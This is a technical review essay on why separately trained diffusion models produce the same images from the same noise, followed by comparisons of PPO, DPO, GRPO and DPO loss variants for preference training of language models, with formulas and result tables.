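
Two diffusion models with no training image in common can generate the same face. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, attribute much of this similarity to simple statistics that any two large random samples of faces share.

Wang and colleagues divided a collection of face photographs into two splits of 30,000 and trained a U-Net and a transformer on each, at 32 by 32 pixels. All four models started from the same 512 noise samples and used a deterministic sampler. Measured by squared pixel difference, pictures from models trained on different splits were closer to each other than to their nearest training images, so copying can't explain the match. The researchers then computed what a model would draw if it used only the mean and covariance of the training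 images. These pictures were nearly identical for the two splits and resembled those from all four networks.

The covariance describes how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. One can break it down into directions in the space of images, called principal components, each with its own variance. A direction might correspond to overall brightness, for instance, or to light coming from the left rather than the right. If the data are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\lambda$ in one direction, the score function at noise level $\sigma$ is $-(x-\mu)/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. As the sampler lowers the noise level, it moves $x$ according to

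$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=-\sigma\times\text{score}=\frac{\sigma\,(x-\mu)}{\lambda+\sigma^2}.$$

The solution keeps $(x-\mu)/\sqrt{\lambda+\sigma^2}$ constant, so the value stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean all the way from noise to picture. For all directions together, this gives the linear sampling formula

$$x_0=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}(\Sigma+\sigma_T^2I)^{-1/2}(x_T-\mu)\;\approx\;\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z,$$

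where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, $x_T$ the starting noise at the highest noise level $\sigma_T$, and $z$ the same noise scaled to a variance of 1. The approximation holds when the starting noise is much stronger than the variation in the images.

Suppose the mean in one direction is zero, and the variance is 100 in one split and 102 in the other. The outputs are $\sqrt{100}\,z=10.0z$ and $\sqrt{102}\,z\approx10.1z$, so if $z$ is 1.5, the models output 15.0 and 15.1. Random splits of this size are usually at least this similar. For Gaussian data, the variances of two samples of 30,000 typically differ by about 1%, and taking the square root halves the percentage difference.

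Trained networks are not linear, but they come close to this behaviour at moderate to high noise levels, where the sampler determines the broad layout of a picture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a Gaussian model approximates the learned score function well at these levels. Fine details depend on low-variance directions, and Wang and colleagues show that two models need much more data before they match in those directions.

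If shared statistics cause the agreement, models trained on splits with different statistics should agree less. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting the faces along the second principal component and taking 3,000 images each from the bottom, the middle and the top. They built another set of 3,000 from both extremes, which changes the variance in that direction without necessarily shifting the mean. Models trained on these sets agreed much less than models trained on two random splits, and those trained on the top and bottom sets produced especially different pictures. This happened with both the U-Net and the transformer, and the U-Net showed it with 10,000 images per set as well.

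The result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Faces at opposite ends of a principal component probably also differ in ways that mean and covariance don't capture, and the networks could have learned those differences. Shared mean and covariance may therefore be necessary for close agreement but not sufficient.

The theory is also better at explaining why models agree than at predicting where they disagree. Pictures closer to the linear prediction matched better across splits, but the correlation was only 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. A more detailed version ranked 1,000 noise samples by how much disagreement they would cause between U-Nets trained on larger pictures, and its rank correlation with the actual disagreement was 0.33. The networks disagreed much more than the theory predicts.

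### Equal distributions without equal pictures

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on two GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and on two variational autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, and found no comparable agreement. They take this as a sign that these models don't capture the underlying distribution well, and connect it to GANs' tendency to leave out parts of the data.

Wang and colleagues give another reason, unrelated to quality. The distribution of a GAN's random vectors $z$ is the same in every direction. Rotating every $z$ before passing it to the generator therefore changes the picture each vector produces but not the overall collection of pictures.

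Suppose the first number in $z$ controls the lighting of a face and the second controls the angle of the head. A second generator might swap the two numbers' roles. Given $(2, 0)$, the first generator draws a brightly lit face looking straight ahead, and the second draws a face in average light turned to the side. Over many random vectors, both draw the same range of faces. The discriminator never receives $z$, so the usual GAN losses don't favour either arrangement.

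A diffusion model doesn't have this freedom. Its noise is laid out on the same pixel grid as the picture, and the training data determine which direction makes a noisy image more probable. Rotating the starting noise would change how it lines up with the directions in which real images vary.

This explanation fits other evidence better. Lin and colleagues found that adversarial training can drift among generators that all satisfy the loss, until an extra term ties each noise vector to a nearby image. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (Asperti and Tonelli, 2022) found, across several generators of human faces, that a simple linear mapping converts the random vectors of one into those of another while preserving most of the information. The generators had apparently learned much the same faces and arranged them differently. Some GANs do leave out parts of the data, but showing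 this requires examining many of their samples, because failing to match another model's image from the same noise isn't evidence of it.

Drawing the same picture from the same noise is a stronger condition than having the same distribution. If two models turn every noise vector into the same picture, their outputs must have the same distribution, because the noise does. But two models with the same distribution canещё draw different pictures from the same noise. For example, if $z$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, a one-pixel model that outputs $z$ has the same distribution as one that outputs $-z$, but whenever one draws a bright pixel the other draws a dark one. So if GANs trained with different losses draw different pictures from the same noise, they could still have learned the same distribution, which is all that Betker's thesis requires.

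But only exact agreement guarantees equal distributions. Real models agree approximately, so they can produce pictures with the same broad appearance and still have learned different things. The linear predictor's pictures resemble those of the networks when compared pixel by pixel, but at 64 by 64 pixels they look worse, especially around edges. Its distribution is also Gaussian, unlike that of real faces. Zhang and colleagues also compared models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections with different classes of objects. Starting from the same noise, these models produced pictures with similar colours and low-level structure but different objects.

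### Whether the data decide

These experiments come closest to directly testing Betker's claim that models trained on the same data produce the same images. The claim holds up well for diffusion models and small images. Convolutional networks and transformers mostly produce the same CIFAR-10 images, and so do models trained with quite different losses. Betker makes the same claim about models that generate an image piece by piece, but this test is hard to extend to them. Wang and colleagues point out that these models make a separate random choice for each piece, so two models have no single starting noise to share.

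The similarity between separately trained models doesn't show that only the data matters. A model that fitted a finite training set perfectly would copy it, so if two models draw the same new face, something other than the training images must have led both away from copying and in the same direction. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) lists three kinds of explanation that researchers have proposed: limited capacity, the effect of the optimization procedure, and preferences built into the architecture. It describes how these interact as unclear. Optimization is part of the training method, but the main comparison can't reveal the effect of using gradient descent or of learning to recover images from noise, because all seven models did both.

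Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed the role of the architecture by shuffling the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same way for every face. Shuffling loses no information, so an ideal model would perform equally well on both versions, since it could put the pixels back, remove the noise and shuffle them again. The trained network did much worse on the shuffled faces because it relies on neighbouring pixels being related. They found that the network separates image from noise using wave-like patterns that follow the contours of objects. This works well for photographs, and it presumably helps networks trained on different photographs reach the same answer.

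Networks can also share a preference that is wrong for the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of discs that varied in only five ways: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. The best solution removes all noise except in those five directions, but the network kept noise in additional wave-like patterns, even after training on 100,000 pictures. Two networks with the same preference could agree closely and both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that diffusion models have learned the true distribution. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), a theoretical study of linear models, likewise treats convergence between models as only one of several distinct aspects of generalization.

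Longer training can also make the models agree less, contrary to what Betker's "long enough" implies. When Wang and colleagues extended training from 50,000 to 250,000 steps, the pictures first approached the linear prediction and later moved away from it. As they moved away, models trained on different splits agreed less. With larger training sets, the pictures stayed relatively close to the linear prediction for about 100,000 steps. This fits the view that networks first learn the statistics shared by both splits and later learn the peculiarities of their own images.

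It may also explain an odd result from Emmerling and colleagues. They trained two U-Nets on only 500 butterfly pictures each, and the two drew similar butterflies when given the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had seen signs of copying even with 1,000 faces. But the butterfly models trained for just 50 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 for the face models, so training may have ended before they began to memorize.

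Fine-tuning a pretrained model can give different results from training one from scratch when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues trained one model from scratch on part of CIFAR-10. They trained another on CIFAR-100, then updated only its attention layers on the same CIFAR-10 images. With small subsets, the fine-tuned model copied less and drew different pictures from the model trained from scratch. With large subsets, the difference was minor. The fine-tuned model had also seen more data, which may have contributed to the difference.

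### Inpainting, ImageNet and Stable Diffusion

Agreement between architectures weakens when the models do something other than generate pictures from noise. Zhang and colleagues tested inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. They covered the central 16 by 16 pixels of CIFAR-10 images, 25% of each image, and removed all randomness from the sampler. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but U-Nets and transformers agreed less with each other. Agreement scores between the two architectures stayed above 0.5 for one picture but fell below 0.3 for another. Covering 61% of the image reduced agreement further.

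Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the partly filled pictures differ from the noisy images used in training, so the networks may handle them differently. Second, the inpainting sampler also uses the slope of the network's prediction, which is how much the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Two functions can have almost equal values but very different slopes. For example, $x$ and $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2.

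*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) separately supports the theory that architectures have different built-in preferences. It reports that convolutional diffusion models favour the kind of wave-like patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues described, but diffusion transformers don't appear to. If so, the two kinds of network agree on ordinary generation because the data constrain them tightly, and their preferences show up where the data constrain them less.

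The evidence is also weaker for larger and more varied data. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 because the pictures are more complex. This is reasonable, since pairs that pass the lower threshold still look very similar. But more pairs pass it, so the ImageNet scores can't show that the models agree as closely as they do on CIFAR-10.

They used the same lower threshold for four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 1,000 starting noises and a single prompt about an astronaut riding a horse. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which trained on the same subset of a large web collection, matched on 63% of the noises. Some of the pairs were mirror images, possibly because of random flipping during training. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which trained on different subsets, matched on less than 21%, even though each later version started from the weights of the one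 before. That fits the idea that data matter a great deal, but versions 1.3 and 1.4 also both started from the weights of version 1.2, so their 63% match is not evidence about large models trained separately from the beginning.

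## Reinforcement learning or direct training on preferences: PPO and DPO

Diffusion and flow matching share an ideal solution, and the two main ways of training a language model on human preferences also share one under certain assumptions. The first is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes answers and a second network scores them. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without a scoring network or reinforcement learning. DPO needs much less compute, so it matters whether PPO produces a better model. In most comparisons, PPO or another method that trains on the model's own answers has done better than DPO, but by very different margins.

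### Two routes from comparisons to a model

Once a language model has learned to predict the next token, developers usually train it to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then train it on preferences. Each example in preference training consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer is to apologize, giving a reason and a new deadline, and the rejected answer is to say that you were busy.

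Both routes usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Zeng and colleagues derive this from the idea that a judge perceives each reward with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and a lead of 2 wins 88% of the time.

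The PPO route starts by training a reward model on the comparisons. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above. The language model $\pi$ then learns to write answers that maximize

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the reference model, usually the SFT model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ, which is zero when they give every answer the same probability. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, so it is less likely to drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

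PPO works in rounds. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes answers that score above the estimate more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model. This is online training, because the model generates the examples during training. DPO is normally offline and uses answers collected beforehand. It needs no reward model or critic, and it doesn't have to generate text during training, which is the slow part of PPO.

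### Deriving the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the reinforcement learning objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\Big].$$

Consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

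$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Inserting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

One can't compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z$ runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, DPO puts the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

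$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\Big),$$

averaged over the comparisons. This is the reward model's loss with the language model acting as its own reward model.

### When the two routes share an optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both routes lead to the same set of best models, however many comparisons there are and whichever answers they cover. The proof needs several conditions:

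- Both routes use the same comparisons, reference model, $\beta$ and model of choice. Bradley–Terry doesn't have to be true for the routes to agree. If it is false, as it can be when many raters with different tastes supply the data, both inherit the error.
- The reward model can express exactly those rewards that the language model can express through its probabilities.
- The language model can represent the best solution.
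- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

The proof concerns a set of best models, and that set can be large. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), DPO has a unique optimum if the comparisons can include any answer and the reference model gives each one some probability. But real data cover only a tiny share of possible answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and people compared only A and B and preferred A 88% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives A and B the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when A is $e^2\approx7.39$ times as likely as B, whatever probability the model gives C.

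| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.705 | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.365 | 0.26 |
| Model 2 | 0.088 | 0.012 | 0.900 | 0.365 | 1.18 |

Model 1 has learned to prefer A. Model 2 nearly always gives an answer that nobody judged, yet its loss is the same.

A reward model trained on these data could score A at 1 and B at −1, but its score for C would also be undetermined by the data. If that score were 0.43, reinforcement learning would lead to Model 1, and if it were 4.02, to Model 2. Either method can therefore produce either model, as the theorem implies. The methods differ in what determines which model results. In reinforcement learning, the score for C depends on what the reward model has learned about good answers in general, and the penalty changes when the language model starts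 writing C more often. Under DPO, C's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on A and B.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a more extreme case, in which the reference model never gives the third answer. PPO can't produce that answer either, because $\pi^*$ is a multiple of the reference probability, which is zero, but DPO may still give it a probability of 0.9. They conclude that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so this strict result doesn't carry over, but the tendency appeared in an experiment with small networks, eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO still gave them low probabilities.

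Probability also shifts away from the data in real language models. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models offline with a close relative of the DPO loss, and the preferred answers in the data became less likely. The probability of the rejected answers fell even further, which is enough to lower the loss. The lost probability must have gone to answers outside the data.

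### PPO against DPO in 2024

The best-known direct comparisons date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. GPT-4 judged PPO's answers better on 42% of prompts and DPO's better on 30%, and called the rest ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains the model on the result. PPO won against iterative DPO on 36% of prompts and lost on 28%.

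On a safety task, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, while PPO reached 99.5%. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the preference data raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it further, to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, level with PPO, but the answers were less helpful. Much of DPO's deficit on safety therefore came from a mismatch between the answers in the data and those the model would write itself.

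The gaps were largest on programming problems. Each score below is the percentage of problems from the APPS collection that Code Llama, with 34 billion weights, solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, first settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, improved settings | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

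With the first settings, PPO performed far worse than iterative DPO or even no preference training. Xu and colleagues reversed the ranking by rescaling the advantages (the gaps between actual and expected reward), using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the trained one. These changes raised PPO's score on introductory problems by 26 points, and tuned PPO beat iterative DPO there by 10. As with the GAN losses, comparing the methods while one was badly tuned would have led to the wrong conclusion about which was better. For DPO, Xu and colleagues varied mainly the data and the starting model, so they may not have found its best settings.

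Unlike ordinary preference training, programming also has a direct test of success, since a program either passes its tests or fails. PPO used the test results as its reward and needed no reward model. On CodeContests, a harder collection of problems, the success rate was 15.2% after SFT. It reached 22.4% with PPO but fell to zero with plain DPO, which trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. The DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets. Because this DPO run failed so completely, it is poor evidence of what a working one would achieve.

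On the competition problems, PPO's lead over iterative DPO grew with model size, from 1.1 points at 7 billion weights to 1.8 at 13 billion and 5.4 at 34 billion. Betker's thesis implies that such gaps should shrink as models grow.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference on general tasks. They started from TÜLU 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, and trained it with each method on five sets of comparisons. For each set, PPO's reward model learned from the same comparisons as DPO, and PPO's prompts came from that set too. They averaged each model's scores over tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. Before preference training, TÜLU 2 averaged 56.8.

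| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by chatbot users) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (answers and rankings by models) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (answers and ratings by models) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every data set, but by only 0.7 points on average. With either method, training on the best of these data sets instead of the worst raised the score by 6.3 points. Across 14 data sets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Part of that range comes from a few harmful data sets. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, for example, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to as little as 58.1. Even so, a developer with a mediocre data set would have gained far more from better data than from switching to PPO.

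PPO and DPO produced models that behaved differently, though their average scores were close because the differences partly cancelled out. Models trained with PPO scored 2.9 points higher than those trained with DPO on programming, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. They were also far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a math question, which may explain their better reasoning scores.

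A developer can also separately improve the parts of PPO that DPO lacks. Replacing a 13-billion-weight reward model with a 70-billion-weight one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Because PPO needs only prompts once it has a reward model, Ivison and colleagues could also train on prompts from GSM8K's training set. With a large reward model, this brought GSM8K accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. On the newer 8-billion-weight Llama 3, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO averaged 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model.

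### Changing only where the answers come from

PPO and DPO differ in their losses, networks and sources of answers, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the source of answers by training offline and online versions with the same loss, IPO. This loss pushes the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference model, towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on pairs from a fixed data set. The online version trained on pairs that the model wrote during training, and a separately trained preference model picked the winner of each pair.

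To measure quality consistently, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion weights to use in place of human raters. They used it to relabel all the training data and judge the final models, most of which had 770 million weights. They tested summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four. It also generally had the higher win rate when the online and offline models had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. The advantage was clearest for summarization and helpfulness. They tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline version but only one fixed setting for the online version, so more tuning can't explain the online advantage.

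Swamy and colleagues ran an even more tightly controlled comparison in 2025. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions. For the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model trained on the original comparisons scored them, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers had tuned offline DPO extensively. GPT-4o judged the summaries, with three seeds per method. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

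This training is less online than PPO, because the model wrote all its summaries in one batch before the training round and didn't write new ones as it changed. One batch was still enough for a clear improvement. A round of this training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human comparisons.

### Why training on the model's own answers helps

The advantage of online training looks paradoxical, because in principle training the language model directly on the comparisons should work just as well. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO, and the summaries that the language model writes add no new information about what people like.

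Data coverage is one explanation. A fixed dataset leaves out most answers, and the DPO loss doesn't measure what happens to the missing ones, as the three-answer example shows. Online training keeps sampling from the model, so a bad answer that becomes common will appear in the samples. Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage is enough by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training a new model on them offline. The new model was trained on the same answers and labels as the online one, but in a different order. On most tasks it did little better than a model with ordinary offline training, though on chatbot conversations it nearly matched the online model. Swamy and colleagues object to a related explanation, that offline training fails to keep the model near the reference model. Their two versions had the same form of penalty and still differed, and earlier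 attempts to add an explicit KL penalty to DPO had closed only part of the gap.

Tang and colleagues favour the explanation that a pair is most useful while the model is likely to write such answers, which would make the order of the examples matter. Shuffling the online pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly did. Offline training on pairs written by the final online model gave only a small improvement over SFT, even though that model was much better than the SFT model. Pairs that included at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they resembled what the model wrote when training began.

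Swamy and colleagues argue that fresh answers can't be the full explanation, because someone with the reward model and unlimited computing power could work out the best language model without sampling any. More answers might still make that model easier to find, just as redundant digits make a sudoku easier. To test this, Swamy's team nearly tripled the number of prompts for the online version, and the win rate barely changed. But the experiment tested whether more answers help, while Tang and colleagues' explanation concerns their timing, so the result does little to weaken it.

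Another of their experiments even supports it. They built a fixed set of comparisons in which the SFT model wrote all the answers and GPT-4o chose the winners. Offline DPO on this set did about as well as a first round of online DPO, although the first online round usually does better. A further online round, with answers from the DPO-trained model, still improved the result.

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than writing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing that it avoids the walls and reaches the exit, while finding one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model gives one score to a finished answer, while a language model has to choose each token in view of everything that could follow. The two may have the same architecture, but the reward model has a simpler function to learn and may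 learn it more accurately from the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches among all language models.

Several results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out human choices more accurately than language models trained with DPO. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size, as one would expect if judging summaries is a fairly simple task. If the account is right, online training should also lose its advantage when checking is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and a further online round raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model by only about one point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap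 with a particular reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to have memorized every reference. Online training did not improve results on that task.

But other explanations predict the same outcomes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed data set covers them much better, and the coverage explanation therefore also predicts a small gap. On the ROUGE-L task, a reward model that can't predict the reference summary would give inaccurate scores, and online training needs accurate scores under any of these explanations. Swamy and colleagues present their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it. All their experiments concern summarization with fairly small models.

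Model size might also close the gap. Tang and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models of up to 11 billion weights. On two of three tasks, the model trained on shuffled online data came much closer to the online model as both grew. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would catch up completely. If it does, that would support Betker's claim that methods converge in large models, but none of these comparisons included models large enough to test this.

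### GRPO and its resemblance to DPO

Developers of reasoning models rely on online reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is particularly popular for reasoning tasks, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO drops PPO's critic. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

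When the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO looks a lot like DPO. In a group of $K$ answers with $m$ correct and $n$ wrong, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction in weight space that makes the correct answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the wrong ones. Without clipping, PPO's limit on the size of a change, which GRPO normally keeps, the update is proportional to

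$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

A DPO update on one pair points along $s_w-s_l$, the same kind of difference between a better and a worse answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that the two methods have the same pairwise updates up to positive weights. Similarly, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast between all correct and all incorrect answers in a group.

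If the contrast is what matters, two answers per prompt might be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this in *It Takes Two* (2025), and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GRPO with groups of two matched GRPO with groups of 16. When one answer is correct and the other is wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the group is in effect one DPO pair. According to the same guide, generation takes about 60% of training time, so generating an eighth as many answers would cut the total time roughly in half.

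The saving depends on how difficult the problems are. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of two has a 50% chance of containing one right and one wrong answer. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, that chance falls below 10%, while a group of 16 has a 56% chance of containing both kinds of answer. The guide therefore recommends small groups for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time. Small groups also make training less steady. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that groups of four moved the model further from its reference model than larger groups did, and that training fluctuated less as groups grew to 40.

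Objectives that match "up to positive weights" can still differ in how they weight each pair. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the model learns to rank that pair correctly, while GRPO's depends on the rest of the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example of two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. When they are the only answers in the group, their advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 shrinks the difference to about 0.9 and turns the second answer's advantage from negative to positive, so GRPO now makes that answer more likely instead of less. No fixed weighting of pairs can reproduce this change, so the paper concludes that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent in general.

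The proofs also take the answers as given, but GRPO's answers come from the current model, while DPO's usually come from a fixed set. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both held the loss constant and found that this difference mattered. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, concludes from a survey of the field that the way developers generate and judge answers affects the result at least as much as the loss does. Song calls this a data-centric view, but it is weaker support for Betker's thesis than it may seem, because Tang's and Swamy's experiments kept the human comparisons the same and changed the procedure that turned them into training examples.

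## Variants of DPO compared under one protocol

Tang's and Swamy's experiments kept the loss fixed and changed where the answers came from, but one can also do the reverse. Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss, usually reporting that theirs works better, and the reports conflict. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared four losses on Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and found that one called KTO scored highest on almost every benchmark. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained the same model on the same preference data with nine losses. Their own loss, SimPO, had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and KTO's win rate was lower than DPO's. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark, since KTO beat DPO on GSM8K in Meng's experiments, 38.5% to 21.8%.

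Two studies from 2026 each compared many losses under a single protocol. One tuned every loss separately, while the other used nearly the same settings for all of them. Both found that hardly any variant beats DPO, but their results for SimPO differ sharply.

### What the variants change

The DPO loss depends on a single number, the gap

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)},$$

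which measures how much more training has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, keeps falling as $h$ grows, so training can go on pushing the two answers apart indefinitely. IPO (identity preference optimization), the loss that Tang and colleagues used, sets a target for the gap instead:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm IPO}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

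With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5. The model reaches it when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is $e^5\approx148$ times what it was in the reference model. If this ratio grows further, the loss rises again.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, $\ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)/|y|$:

$$\mathcal L_{\rm SimPO}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-\gamma\big).$$

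Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. Meng and colleagues wanted the loss to use roughly the quantity that guides generation, which doesn't involve the reference model. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own loss, the preferred answer was less likely per token than the rejected one. When they removed the division by length, the length-controlled win rate on Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text.

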